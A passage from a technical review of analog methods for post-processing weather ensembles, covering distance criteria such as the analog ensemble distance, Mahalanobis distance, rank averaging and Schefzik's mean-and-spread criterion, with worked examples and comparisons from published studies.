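The analog methods differ much less in skill from one another than from the raw ensemble. For light rain, the basic method was as skilful six days ahead as the raw ensemble was one day ahead. The sample is so large that differences of about 0.001 are statistically significant, but a forecaster would hardly notice most of them. Hamill and Whitaker warn that their way of averaging gives wet places more weight and overstates the skill at a typical place. This affects the absolute values more than the ranking of the methods.

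In *New Experimental PQPF products from CDC*, Whitaker, Hamill and Wei reported that analog forecasts from this archive in some cases gained two to three days of lead time over the US weather service's operational ensemble of the time. NOAA, which runs the weather service, suggested them to forecasters in training material as a way to judge rare heavy rain. That version matched the ensemble means of both rainfall and precipitable water, the total water vapour in the column of air above a place.

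The second row of the table shows why correcting each member separately was not enough. This method adjusts the forecast amounts so that, over many years, they have the same distribution as the observed amounts. In northern Mississippi in August, heavy rain was more common in the observations than in the forecasts, so the method raised a forecast of 30 mm to about 45 mm. But heavy rain seldom fell on the days the model forecast it. On days with forecasts above about 17 mm, the observed rain averaged less than the forecast, so the correction went in the wrong direction. Analogs avoid this mistake because they use the rain that followed similar past forecasts.

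### How much the method matters compared with regression

Logistic regression used the same archive without selecting similar days. It estimates the probability of exceeding a threshold $T$ as

$$P(y>T) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1 x_1+\beta_2 x_2)}},$$

where $x_1$ is the square root of the ensemble-mean rainfall, $x_2$ is the ensemble-mean precipitable water, and the coefficients $\beta$ come from 2,184 past days at each grid point. It did slightly better than the basic analog method on day one and slightly worse on days two to five. Part of its advantage on day one came from precipitable water, which the basic analog method did not use. With that variable added to the analog search, the gap at 2.5 mm fell from 0.008 to 0.003.

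For heavy rain, at the 25 mm threshold, the regression's high probabilities were too high and the analogs' were too low. The regression has to estimate new coefficients for every threshold, while one set of analogs gives the probability for any threshold. With a 25-year archive, either method recovers most of the available skill from the ensemble mean, but the comparison does not show that selecting similar days is better than fitting a curve to all days.

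### Why matching each member did worse

To test whether the members contain information that the mean does not, Hamill and Whitaker compared each member with past forecasts of the same member. They kept the five closest dates for each, which gave 75 dates, some repeated. This was slightly better than matching the mean on day one but worse on every later day. By day six, its skill was about a fifth lower at 2.5 mm and a third lower at 25 mm. Allowing any member to match any other member did not help either.

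They suspect that averaging filters out chaotic error growth, which hides the predictable part of the weather at longer lead times. An invented case shows how large this effect can be. Let the predictable part vary from day to day with a variance of 1, and let chaos add a further, independent variance of 2 to the outcome and to each of 15 members. A single member then has a correlation of 0.33 with the outcome, while the ensemble mean has a correlation of 0.54. With an unlimited archive and all values measured from the climatological average, the two searches give these forecasts:

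| Forecast | Centre | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Analogs of the ensemble mean | 0.88 × today's ensemble mean | 1.46 |
| Analogs of each member, pooled | 0.33 × today's ensemble mean | 1.70 |
| Climatology | 0 | 1.73 |

Matching each member separately gives a forecast close to climatology, even though it uses all 15 members. Each member's analogs already contain the full uncertainty of a forecast based on that member alone, and pooling them adds the differences between members. The loss of skill in Hamill and Whitaker's test was largest in the cool season. They think that in summer, systematic model errors, which averaging cannot remove, limited skill more than chaos did.

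The test compared the members one at a time, so it does not show whether using the spread, or comparing the ensemble as a whole distribution, would improve the search.

### What else to match besides the rainfall itself

Adding precipitable water to the criterion, weighted 30 percent against 70 percent for rainfall, improved the skill a little at every lead time. The gain was clearest for light rain in the warm season, when the model's rainfall may depend on details of how it simulates thunderstorms and the amount of moisture in the air gives a second indication of rain.

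Adding temperature and wind reduced the skill, except for small gains on day six. This variant summed the squared differences in millimetres, kelvins and metres per second, so a difference of 5 K counted as much as a difference of 5 mm, and rainfall had less influence on the choice of days. Hamill and Whitaker attribute the loss of skill to the fixed weighting, and note that temperature and wind may still be useful in some circumstances. These analogs would also suit a user who needs the probability of cold, wind and rain together, which analogs chosen for rainfall alone could hardly provide.

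The basic method also gave probabilities that were too low, especially at short lead times. Light rain is much more common than heavy rain, so the closest past forecasts tended to be slightly drier than today's. The same tendency makes extreme forecasts too mild, but it affected ordinary wet days as well. Hamill and Whitaker corrected this by comparing ranks instead of amounts. At each grid point, the program ranks today's forecast and each past forecast among the archived forecasts, then adds up the absolute differences in rank over the 16 points. This selects similar numbers of wetter and drier forecasts. The probabilities became more reliable and the skill for light rain rose, but the skill at 25 mm fell slightly because those forecasts were less sharp.

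The best size for the search region depended on the lead time. With only the four central grid points, the skill at 25 mm rose from 0.173 to 0.186 on day one but fell on day six. Hamill and Whitaker attribute this to errors in where the model places rain, which a small region cannot account for. On average, the observed rain best matched the forecast at a location 4.85 fine grid cells (about 155 km) away for one-day forecasts and 8.64 cells (about 275 km) away for five-day forecasts.

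Neighbouring areas often have different analog dates, which can produce sudden jumps in probability at the borders between them. To smooth these jumps, Hamill and Whitaker averaged the probabilities from up to nine overlapping search regions, giving more weight to regions centred near the forecast point. This version had the highest skill for light rain at every lead time.

### The analog ensemble distance

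When a criterion includes several variables, it needs a rule for adding differences in different units. The rule that most analog ensembles use comes from Luca Delle Monache and colleagues, who introduced it in 2011 for a single model run. Fanfarillo and colleagues use the same rule. In simpler symbols than theirs, the distance between the current forecast $F$ for time $t$ and a past forecast $A$ for time $t'$, at the same station and lead time, is

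$$D(F,A) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\frac{d_i}{\sigma_i}, \qquad d_i = \sqrt{\sum_{j=-h}^{h}\bigl(F_i(t+j)-A_i(t'+j)\bigr)^2}.$$

- The sum inside $d_i$ takes one variable $i$ and adds the squared differences between the two forecasts over a short time window, from $h$ steps before the target time to $h$ steps after it. Because of this window, a day on which the wind is rising through 7 m/s does not match a day on which it is falling through 7 m/s.
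- The square root returns the sum to the variable's own unit.
- Dividing by $\sigma_i$, the standard deviation of past forecasts of that variable at that station and lead time, removes the unit. A difference of 2 m/s then counts for more at a sheltered station, where the wind varies little, than on an exposed coast.
- The weight $w_i$ sets how much the variable matters, and the sum in $D$ adds the results for all $n$ variables.

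Suppose the forecast has wind speeds of 6, 7 and 8 m/s at 11:00, 12:00 and 13:00, and temperatures of 10, 11 and 12 °C. The past forecasts have standard deviations of 2 m/s and 5 °C, and both weights are 1. The archive contains two candidates.

| Past forecast | Wind (m/s) | Temperature (°C) | Root for wind | Root for temperature | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 October | 7, 9, 10 | 9, 9, 10 | 3 | 3 | 3/2 + 3/5 = 2.1 |
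| 21 October | 7, 7, 8 | 12, 14, 18 | 1 | 7 | 1/2 + 7/5 = 1.9 |

21 October has the smaller distance, so the program selects it. If the program had added the roots without dividing by the standard deviations, it would have selected 8 October, with a distance of 6 against 8 for 21 October. Doubling the weight for temperature also makes 8 October the closer match, at 2.7 against 3.3. The weights can therefore matter as much as the formula, and forecasters often optimise them on past data.

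The formula squares differences within each variable but not across variables, so a day that is off by two standard deviations in wind and matches perfectly in temperature is as close as a day that is off by one standard deviation in each. With ordinary straight-line distance, the second day would be closer. Wind direction needs separate treatment because 359° and 1° differ by only two degrees, not 358. Fanfarillo and colleagues use direction, along with wind speed, temperature and pressure, to forecast wind speed. Most applications use only a handful of variables like this, as *Weather Analogs with a Machine Learning Similarity Metric for Renewable Resource Forecasting* (2021) notes, although weather models provide hundreds.

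### One model run against a calibrated ensemble

In *Probabilistic Weather Prediction with an Analog Ensemble* (2013), Delle Monache and colleagues tested whether a single run could compete with a full ensemble. They forecast wind speed at 10 m and temperature at 2 m above the ground, up to 48 hours ahead, at 550 stations in the contiguous United States between 23 April and 31 July 2011. The analogs came from 12 to 15 months of past runs of one Canadian weather model. They compared the results with a 21-member Canadian regional ensemble calibrated with logistic regression, and with the single run calibrated the same way.

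The analog ensemble was reliable, and its spread was larger in weather situations with larger forecast errors. It was at least as skillful as both regressions and took less computation than the calibrated ensemble. A forecaster with only one model run and about a year of archived data can therefore issue well-calibrated forecasts for a single variable at a station.

The test covered about a hundred days in spring and summer and only forecasts up to two days ahead, when ensemble members have had little time to diverge. Hamill and Whitaker's results suggest that the ensemble mean gains its advantage over a single run at longer lead times. The test also changed both the forecast system and the calibration method, so it does not show whether ensemble information would have improved the analog search itself.

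### Three ways to combine variables

Dividing by the standard deviation makes the units comparable, but it treats the variables as if they were unrelated. Temperature and dew point (the temperature at which the air becomes saturated, a measure of its moisture) tend to rise and fall together, so a warm, humid air mass counts as different twice. The Mahalanobis distance allows for this correlation. If $u$ and $v$ are the differences in two variables, each divided by its standard deviation, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the variables, it is

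$$D_M = \sqrt{\frac{u^2 - 2\rho uv + v^2}{1-\rho^2}}.$$

When $\rho = 0$, this is the straight-line distance. When $\rho$ is positive, the distance is smaller if both variables differ in the same direction and larger if they differ in opposite directions.

Ranks have no units, so they can be averaged across different variables. *EnScale* (Schillinger, Samarin and colleagues, 2026) does this in an analog method that serves as a baseline for its machine-learning model. Both methods turn the coarse output of a global climate model into detailed regional weather. For each of five variables, the analog method computes the straight-line distance between the maps of two days and ranks all candidate days by that distance. It then averages each day's five ranks and keeps the five days with the lowest averages within a 50-day calendar window. Hamill and Whitaker's rank method instead ranks the rainfall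 amounts themselves and then compares those ranks.

In the following example, today's forecast is a temperature of 20 °C and a dew point of 5 °C. Both variables have a standard deviation of 5 °C, and their correlation is 0.8. The first distance is the analog ensemble distance for a single time with equal weights.

| Past day | Temperature (°C) | Dew point (°C) | Analog ensemble distance | Mahalanobis distance | Average rank |
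|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May | 22.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.58 | 2.5 |
| 11 May | 24.5 | 9.5 | 1.8 | 0.95 | 3.5 |
| 19 May | 20.5 | 11.0 | 1.3 | 1.87 | 2.0 |
| 27 May | 21.0 | 20.0 | 3.2 | 4.74 | 3.5 |
| 2 June | 21.5 | −7.5 | 2.8 | 4.58 | 3.5 |

Each criterion selects a different day. The analog ensemble distance selects 4 May, when both variables differed from today's by half a standard deviation. The Mahalanobis distance selects 11 May, when both were 4.5 °C higher than today and the gap between them was the same, 15 °C. Averaging ranks selects 19 May because its temperature is the closest and its dew point is the third closest, although that dew point is 6 °C away.

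The best analog depends on what the forecaster wants to predict. The gap between temperature and dew point determines how easily fog forms, so 11 May might be the best choice for forecasting fog. For forecasting the temperature itself, 19 May might be better.

Unlike the distances, rank averaging can change its choice when days that no criterion would select are removed from the archive. Without 27 May and 2 June, for example, the average ranks would be 1.5 for 4 May and 2.0 for 19 May, and the choice would change. This sensitivity is small with thousands of days, and ranks prevent one variable with a few huge values, such as rain, from dominating the choice. The Mahalanobis distance is less reliable when the criterion compares many correlated values, such as the same variable at neighbouring grid points, because it magnifies differences in rare combinations of values, many of which are noise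 in a short archive.

Few studies compare these rules directly. *Forest-based methods and ensemble model output statistics for rainfall ensemble forecasting* (2017) reports that the analog ensemble distance outperformed both the straight-line and the Mahalanobis distance for rainfall in France. Schillinger and colleagues chose their rank averaging because it makes the result independent of units and of any prior transformation of the data, but they did not test it against other rules.

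The analog ensembles were too narrow. For temperature, the average distance between two ensemble members was 338, while the average distance between a member and the true map was 411. In a calibrated ensemble, the two distances would be equal. The program draws members at random from only five days, with replacement, so two members are identical one time in five. Even five perfect analogs would therefore give a ratio of about 0.8 between the two distances, close to the observed 0.82. The narrowness comes mainly from keeping so few days, so it is not evidence against averaging ranks.

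## Matching the ensemble mean and the spread together

The usual way to add the spread to a search that compares ensemble means is a criterion from Schefzik's *A similarity-based implementation of the Schaake shuffle* (2018, first appeared in 2016). Schefzik needed it to build a dependence template. The original Schaake shuffle (Clark et al., 2004) takes its template from observations made within seven days of the same calendar date in other years, regardless of today's forecast. Clark and colleagues had suggested preferring past dates that resemble the forecast conditions, and Schefzik developed a procedure for doing so.

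### Schefzik's criterion

Let the forecast cover $L$ margins. In margin $\ell$, today's ensemble has mean $m_\ell$ and spread $s_\ell$, and the ensemble of a past day has mean $m'_\ell$ and spread $s'_\ell$. The criterion is

$$\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(m_\ell-m'_\ell\right)^2+\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(s_\ell-s'_\ell\right)^2}.$$

Without the second sum, this is the distance that Hamill and Whitaker used for mean rainfall at 16 grid points. The second sum treats the spreads the same way and gives them equal weight.

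Schefzik tested the criterion on temperature forecasts for Vienna, Bratislava and Budapest, so $L$ was 3. In an invented example, the ensemble means for the three cities are 30, 31 and 32 °C today and 29, 31 and 34 °C on a past day. The squared differences are 1, 0 and 4, which average 1.67. The spreads are 1.0, 1.2 and 0.9 °C today and 1.3, 1.2 and 1.5 °C on the past day, so their squared differences are 0.09, 0 and 0.36, which average 0.15. The criterion is the square root of the sum of the two averages, 1.82, which gives 1.35 °C.

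The program computes this number for every date in the archive and keeps the dates with the lowest values, one for each member of the new ensemble. It uses the same dates for all margins, so a past day only has to match well on average across them. A day that is 3 °C off in one city and exact in the other two gets the same value as a day that is 1.7 °C off in all three.

### Schefzik's reasons

For temperature, the ensemble mean partly indicates the season. The closest matches to a forecast of 28 °C in Vienna will be in summer, even without a rule about dates. Flos, François and colleagues (2025) relied on this in *COBASE*, which compared several ways of restoring dependence. For the ordinary Schaake shuffle, they drew dates from within 14 days of the calendar date, but their similarity search covered about four years of forecasts without such a limit.

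The ensemble mean only partly indicates the season, though. A noon forecast of 12 °C may occur in April or October, and a wind forecast of 5 m/s in any month. Schefzik links the mean to the season only for temperature, and suggests that a weighting function for the season might improve the criterion.

The spread is meant to represent the forecast's uncertainty. If calm and uncertain days have the same means, as in the earlier example, only the second sum can separate them.

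The criterion also doesn't depend on how the members are numbered, which suits exchangeable members such as the 50 perturbed ones in the ECMWF ensemble. The archive needs to store only two numbers per margin and day, and past ensembles can have more or fewer members than today's.

In some ensembles the numbering does carry information. The Austrian regional system ALADIN-LAEF had 17 members, and its perturbed members used different versions of the model physics, so one member could be consistently too warm. The mean and spread do not show which member was warm. Schefzik expects that other criteria may work better for such ensembles. Flos and colleagues also warn that the method's suitability for these ensembles depends on the criterion, although they applied Schefzik's formula to ALADIN-LAEF unchanged.

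### What the number measures

Schefzik introduced the formula without deriving it, but it has a precise meaning in terms of the 2-Wasserstein distance between distributions. If each distribution is pictured as a pile of sand, the squared 2-Wasserstein distance is the smallest average squared distance the grains must travel to turn one pile into the other. Le Coz, Tantet and colleagues (2023), in *A barycenter-based approach for the multi-model ensembling of subseasonal forecasts*, apply this to ensembles by placing an equal share of the sand on each member.

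For a single quantity, the cheapest plan keeps the grains in order, so each quantile of the first distribution moves to the same quantile of the second. A normal distribution with mean $m_1$ and standard deviation $s_1$ has the quantiles $m_1 + s_1 z$, where $z$ is the matching quantile of the standard normal distribution. A grain at $z$ therefore travels $(m_1-m_2)+(s_1-s_2)z$, and the square of that is

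$$(m_1-m_2)^2 + 2(m_1-m_2)(s_1-s_2)\,z + (s_1-s_2)^2z^2.$$

Over the whole distribution $z$ averages 0 and $z^2$ averages 1. The middle term drops out, which leaves

$$W_2^2 = (m_1-m_2)^2+(s_1-s_2)^2.$$

Schefzik's criterion replaces each margin's ensemble with a normal distribution of the same mean and spread. For each margin, it computes the squared distance between today's distribution and the past day's, which is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in spreads. It then averages these squared distances over the margins and takes the square root.

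Real ensembles are not exactly normal. The general formula adds a third term, $2s_1s_2(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the matched quantiles of the two distributions. This term is zero whenever one distribution is a shifted and stretched copy of the other, so the two-term formula also holds for many distributions that are not normal. Schefzik, Flesch and Goncalves (2021), in *Fast identification of differential distributions in single-cell RNA-sequencing data with waddR*, use the general formula to study gene activity in cells, and they name weather ensembles as another possible use.

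The third term matters when the members form separate groups, for example because a cold front may or may not have passed by noon. Suppose today's members are 18, 18, 22 and 22 °C, and a past day's were 17.2, 19.6, 20.4 and 22.8 °C. Both ensembles have a mean of 20 °C and the same spread, so Schefzik's criterion is zero. The 2-Wasserstein distance is 1.26 °C, because it compares the members in ranked order, and each pair differs by 0.8 or 1.6 °C.

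The criterion also ignores how the margins vary together. In the earlier example of two neighbouring stations, one ensemble had the members (10, 10) and (12, 12) and the other had (10, 12) and (12, 10). Each station has the same mean and spread in both ensembles, so the criterion is again zero, even though moving one ensemble onto the other in two dimensions takes 2 °C per member. This is a weakness when the selected past days serve as a dependence template. They may still have the right dependence, but only if the means and spreads help predict it.

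Both omissions can only lower the number, so a high value shows that two forecasts differ, but a low value is weaker evidence that they are alike.

Le Coz and colleagues keep the correlations by approximating each ensemble with a multivariate normal distribution that has a full covariance matrix. The margins are the successive lead times of one variable. They use the distance between these distributions to combine forecasts from several models, but it could also rank past days in an analog search. For 12 margins, however, the covariance matrix has 78 distinct entries, compared with 12 spreads, and many of them are poorly estimated from a small ensemble.

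### Standard deviations or variances

Lakatos and colleagues included the similarity-based shuffle in their comparison of methods for ten lead times, and attributed the criterion to Schefzik. The formula they print is

$$\Delta = \sqrt{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(m_\ell-m'_\ell\right)^2+\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(s_\ell^2-s'^2_\ell\right)^2}.$$

It differs from Schefzik's in two ways. It compares variances instead of standard deviations, and it does not divide the first sum by $L$.

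With a single margin, $L$ is 1 and the missing division makes no difference, so the effect of the variances is visible. Today's ensemble has a mean of 20 °C and a spread of 1.0 °C, and the archive holds three candidates. The lowest value in each column marks the closest day. The last column divides the difference in means by 8 °C and the difference in spreads by 0.5 °C.

| Past day | Mean (°C) | Spread (°C) | Standard deviations | Variances, in °C | Variances, in °F | Mean and spread scaled separately |
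|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.80 | 0.13 |
| B | 20.2 | 1.8 | 0.82 | 2.25 | 7.27 | 1.60 |
| C | 20.2 | 1.3 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 2.26 | 0.60 |

Day B is closer to today than day A is when the distance uses standard deviations (0.82 against 1.00), but day A is closer when it uses variances computed from values in °C (1.00 against 2.25). The ranking changes because the standard deviations of today and day B differ by 0.8, while their variances, 1.0 and 3.24, differ by 2.24.

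The difference between two variances is the difference between the spreads multiplied by their sum, so the same gap in spread counts for more when both spreads are large. Raising the spread from 1.0 to 1.3 °C increases the variance by 0.69 °C², and raising it from 4.0 to 4.3 °C increases the variance by 2.49 °C². When the margins are lead times from one to ten days, the later days usually have larger spreads, so they dominate a comparison of variances. Comparing standard deviations gives a gap of 0.3 °C the same weight on every day.

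The variance version also mixes units, because the first sum is in squared degrees and the second in degrees to the fourth power. Converting from °C to °F multiplies differences between means by 1.8 but differences between variances by 3.24, so the closest day changes from C to A. With standard deviations, both terms scale by the same factor, and the order stays C, B, A in any unit. Switching from °C to kelvins changes nothing in either version, because it only shifts the zero point.

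A forecaster could still use variances, but the choice of unit would then implicitly change the weight of the spread relative to the mean. This is true for wind in m/s or knots and for rain in millimetres or inches.

### Is the missing 1/L a misprint?

Leaving out the division in both sums would not change the ranking, since it would multiply every value by the same number. Leaving it out of only the sum for the means does change the ranking, because the means then count $L$ times as much relative to the spreads.

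With ten lead times, the two departures from Schefzik's formula can offset each other. If one past day differs from today at all ten lead times as day A does, and another as day B does, the printed formula gives $\sqrt{10 \times 1.00} = 3.16$ for the first and $\sqrt{10 \times 0.04 + 5.02} = 2.33$ for the second. B is therefore closer, as it is with Schefzik's formula. If the formula used variances and included both divisions, A would be closer.

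This agreement depends on the size of the spreads. If both spreads are near $s$, the printed formula weights the squared difference in spread about $4s^2/L$ times as heavily as Schefzik's formula does. For ten lead times, that factor is 1 at a spread of about 1.6 °C, about a quarter at 0.8 °C and more than 6 at 4 °C.

The missing division is probably a slip. Lakatos and colleagues present the formula as Schefzik's and do not mention changing it. Schefzik divides both sums by $L$, and so do Flos and colleagues, who also use standard deviations. A deliberate change would also be odd, because it would make the spread matter less with each added margin.

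But the formula is identical in the 2022 preprint and the 2023 journal version, although the journal version has changes elsewhere, such as a window of 30 days around the calendar date for the ordinary Schaake shuffle on temperature. The variances look deliberate, because the instructions for the method also include computing the variance at each lead time. Only the program that produced the results could show whether the division is missing there too.

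Lakatos and colleagues found that choosing similar dates brought no significant gain over simpler methods, but the criterion they tested may not have been Schefzik's, which affects how much weight to give the finding. A newer paper, *Score-optimized copula coupling for multivariate ensemble post-processing* (Lakatos, 2026), uses the similarity-based shuffle as a benchmark for wind and temperature in Germany. It doesn't resolve this uncertainty, because it describes the criterion only in words, as a comparison of characteristics such as the mean and spread.

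The R package depPPR, by Saunders and Whan, implements Schefzik's version. It computes the standard deviation of each margin, divides both sums by the number of margins and adds them without weights. The package returns the observations from as many past dates as the forecast has members, whereas Schefzik's method allows the two numbers to differ. It warns that forecasts with several variables should be standardised but leaves this to the user, and it does not check that the archive contains enough dates.

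### When the mean swamps the spread

Schefzik's formula gives equal weight to a one-degree difference in the mean and a one-degree difference in the spread, although the two are not equally common. At a station with cold winters and warm summers, the ensemble mean might vary over the year with a standard deviation of 8 °C, and the spread with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. For two days picked at random, the squared difference would then average 128 for the means and 0.5 for the spreads.

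The spread can still matter because the search picks the closest days rather than random ones. With one station and a long archive, many past days have a mean within 0.2 °C of today's. Among those days, one with the same spread as today has a value of at most 0.2, while one whose spread is 1 °C larger has a value of at least 1.0, so the spread determines which of them the search picks.

With several stations or a short archive, even the best matches may be off by 2 °C in the mean. A day with the right spread then has a value of 2.00, and a day whose spread is 1 °C too large has a value of $\sqrt{4+1} = 2.24$. Doubling the spread from 1 °C to 2 °C therefore raises the value only as much as another quarter of a degree of error in the mean. The selected days are likely to be a mixture of calm and uncertain ones, as if the criterion had compared only the means.

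Seasonal variation contributes to this because it spreads the archive over a wide range of temperatures, so few days are close to today's. The archives in such tests can be short. For wind, Lakatos and colleagues chose 52 dates from the preceding 365 days, so about one day in seven counted as similar.

### Scaling and weighting the spread

Schefzik advises standardising the forecasts when the variables have different units or magnitudes. This does not change the balance between mean and spread. For example, subtracting 12 °C from every member and dividing by 8 °C makes differences in the mean and in the spread both eight times smaller, so day B remains closer than day A.

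To change the balance, the forecaster has to scale the two terms separately. The last column of the table does this using the two standard deviations from the example. Day A has a value of 0.13, because its mean is only an eighth of a standard deviation from today's and its spread is identical. Day B has a value of 1.60, because its spread differs from today's by 0.8 °C, which is a large difference for a spread. Day A becomes the closest match, although its mean is the furthest from today's.

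Separate scaling is one way of putting a weight $w$ on the spread term:

$$\Delta_w = \sqrt{\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(m_\ell-m'_\ell\right)^2+\frac{w}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(s_\ell-s'_\ell\right)^2}.$$

With weight $w$, a gap of 1 °C in the spread counts as much as a gap of $\sqrt{w}$ °C in the mean. The search compares only means when $w = 0$, and Schefzik's formula has $w = 1$. Days A and B are equally close when $w = 1.5$, and A is closer for any larger weight. Dividing the gap in the mean by 8 °C and the gap in the spread by 0.5 °C corresponds to $w = (8/0.5)^2 = 256$, so a gap of 1 °C in the spread counts as much as a gap of 16 °C in the mean.

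Such a large weight is risky because the spread computed from an ensemble has sampling error. If the members on two days are independent draws from normal distributions with a true spread of 1 °C, the computed spreads typically differ by about $1/\sqrt{M-1}$ °C, where $M$ is the number of members. This is 0.25 °C for 17 members and 0.14 °C for 50. At $w = 256$, a chance difference of 0.25 °C counts as much as a 4 °C difference in the mean, so the search would pass over days with the right temperature because of noise.

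A larger weight on the spread selects days whose ensemble spread is closer to today's, so the width of the analog ensemble follows the ensemble spread more closely. It also admits days whose ensemble means are further from today's, which adds error. The best weight depends on how well the spread predicts the forecast error, how many members the ensemble has and how long the archive is, and it may differ between stations. Where the means vary strongly with the season, limiting the search to a window around the calendar date reduces their range, so a smaller weight is enough for the spread to affect the selection.

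### Spreads as extra predictors in an analog ensemble

The analog ensemble distance accepts any list of predictors, so it can include the spread as well as the mean. *Analog-based post-processing of the ALADIN-LAEF ensemble predictions in complex terrain* (Odak Plenković, Schicker and colleagues, 2020) forecasts wind speed at 29 Austrian stations using the ensemble means and spreads of six variables (wind speed, wind direction, temperature, relative humidity, pressure and precipitation). The formula scales each predictor by its own variability, so means and spreads start out on the same scale, as in the last column of the table.

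They reduced the influence of the spreads with a single multiplier. First they chose the weights of the means separately for each station. They fixed the weight of wind speed at 1, added the other variables one at a time, and tried weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 for each, keeping the value with the lowest CRPS. The data came from January and July 2017, which were in neither the archive nor the final test. They then tried multipliers of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 for the spreads, and used 0 if none of these improved the forecasts.

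The weight of each variable's spread is the weight of its ensemble mean times the multiplier. In their example, the means have weights of 0.75 for temperature, 0.5 for humidity and 0 for precipitation, and the multiplier is 0.2. The spreads then have weights of 0.15, 0.1 and 0.

At most of the stations, the best multiplier was about 0.4, so including the spreads helped, but with less than half the influence of the means. This fits the argument about noise, since ALADIN-LAEF had only 17 members, although the wind itself may also depend less on the spread than on the mean. Adding the spreads improved the final forecasts only slightly over matching the means alone.

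Using a single multiplier for all six spreads keeps the tuning manageable. Separate weights, with six possible values each, would require testing 46,656 combinations at every station, and two months of data could hardly distinguish the best combinations from those that scored well by chance. The drawback is that a spread can never matter more than the mean of the same variable. If the mean pressure had a weight of 0, for example, the search would ignore the spread of the pressure forecasts even when it indicated an approaching storm of uncertain timing.

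When the means match poorly, the spread has more influence on the analog ensemble distance than on Schefzik's criterion, because the analog ensemble distance adds the differences across predictors without squaring them. If a past day differs by two standard deviations in the mean and one in the spread, the analog ensemble distance with equal weights is 3, compared with 2.24 for the root of the summed squares. The difference in spread adds 1 to the analog ensemble distance however poor the match in the mean is, or 0.4 with a multiplier of 0.4.

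## Matching every member, the whole distribution or the whole trajectory

Two ensembles with the same mean and spread can still predict different weather, as in the earlier example of a cold front that may or may not have passed by noon. Suppose half the members put the temperature near 12 °C and half near 20 °C, with an uncertainty of 1 °C around each value, so the mean is 16 °C and the spread 4.1 °C. A search by mean and spread will also select past days on which the members lay evenly around 16 °C. If the outcomes on those days follow a normal distribution with that mean and spread, the analog ensemble gives a 37 percent chance of a temperature between 14 and 18 °C. The true chance is 2 percent, because that range lies between the two groups.

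Skewness, the lopsidedness of a distribution, can also matter. When most members forecast a small rise in a river and a few forecast a flood, the mean and spread may be the same as on a day when all members forecast a moderate rise. Baran, Hemri and El Ayari (2019), in *Statistical Postprocessing of Water Level Forecasts Using Bayesian Model Averaging*, point out the same weakness in EMOS. It reduces the ensemble to a few summary numbers, and the normal or gamma distribution it usually produces cannot have two peaks.

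But a small ensemble gives only a rough estimate of the distribution's shape. Skewness is 0 for a normal distribution and 2 for the strongly lopsided exponential distribution. By chance, 17 members drawn from a normal distribution typically show a skewness of about 0.5 in either direction, and 50 members about 0.3. A criterion that compares shapes will therefore partly compare sampling noise.

### Separate analogs for each member

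A forecaster can keep the shape by using every member in the search. Each member can be a separate predictor in a single distance, which gives 50 predictors for one margin of a 50-member ensemble. Alternatively, the forecaster can find analogs for each member separately and pool the observations, as Hamill and Whitaker did for rainfall. In the cold front example, half of the searches would be for days near 12 °C and half for days near 20 °C, so the pooled observations could also form two groups.

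Eckel and Delle Monache (2016), in *A hybrid NWP-analog ensemble*, made this separate search into a general method (NWP stands for numerical weather prediction). It finds $m$ analogs for each member of a small ensemble of $n$ members, which gives $m \times n$ observations. They use several runs because a single run may miss some of the ways errors grow in today's weather. A few runs should show the main ones with little computation. The analogs then fill in the distribution and convert the model's values into what the station records.

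In *Optimization of the Analog Ensemble Method* (2013), Delle Monache, Eckel and colleagues reported the first results, using five members of the Canadian regional ensemble and varying the number of analogs for each. This hybrid could outperform the full 21-member ensemble after calibration, with less computation. But its skill levelled off as they added analogs, because the additional days were less similar and more of them were the same across members. An ordinary analog ensemble from one run of a finer-resolution model did best.

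Eckel and Delle Monache then raised the number of members to ten. Their talk *A Hybrid, NWP-Analog Ensemble* (2015) describes a test on the same 550 American stations and 100 days in 2011 that they used to compare a single run with a calibrated ensemble. Each search covered between 357 and 455 past days. Running ten members on a 33-km grid took about as much computing as the single 15-km run they used for the ordinary analog ensemble.

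Several members may match the same past day. Eckel and delle Monache (2015) explain in *A Hybrid, Analog-NWP Ensemble* that a repeated day may rightly give more weight to a likely outcome, or it may overweight one part of the distribution. In one temperature forecast for the Seattle-Tacoma airport, the same day in July 2010 was among the eight closest days for six of the ten members, so its observation, 18 °C, could enter the ensemble six times. In their test, allowing repeats worked better than forcing every member to use different days.

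The best number of analogs also changed with the rarity of the event. The ordinary analog ensemble worked best with 30 analogs for wind speeds above the local median and with 16 for the windiest 2 percent of cases. The hybrid needed more analogs per member for rare winds, 20 instead of 12. With ten members, that makes 200 observations, many of them repeats, from an archive of little more than a year.

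In the 2016 paper, the hybrid gave better probabilistic forecasts of temperature than either the ordinary analog ensemble or the model ensemble calibrated with logistic regression, but it did worse than both for wind speed. The 2015 talk shows part of the reason. At a lead time of 30 hours, the hybrid's forecasts of strong wind and low temperature both had too much spread. The wind forecasts were less reliable than those of the ordinary analog ensemble, while the temperature forecasts were about as reliable.

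Pooling would be expected to produce too much spread, because it adds the differences between members. This extra spread is useful only if the members differ more on days when the forecast is less certain. Eckel and Delle Monache found that the Canadian ensemble had some ability to show this for temperature and none for wind, which fits the results. An earlier abstract by Delle Monache and Eckel (2014), *A Hybrid, NWP-Analog Ensemble*, suggests that the members were too alike because they all used the same model configuration, and that the hybrid might work best with an ensemble built from several models.

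The hybrid and ordinary analogs differed in model grid as well as in number of runs. The finer model may simulate local winds better, so the poor result for wind does not by itself show that the members held no useful information.

### Why member 3 should not be matched with member 3

Using each member as a separate predictor means comparing today's member 1 with the past member 1, today's member 2 with the past member 2, and so on. The distance then depends on how the members are numbered, although it should not if they are exchangeable. *The concept of exchangeability in ensemble forecasting* (Bröcker and Kantz, 2011) defines exchangeable members as those whose joint distribution stays the same when they are reordered.

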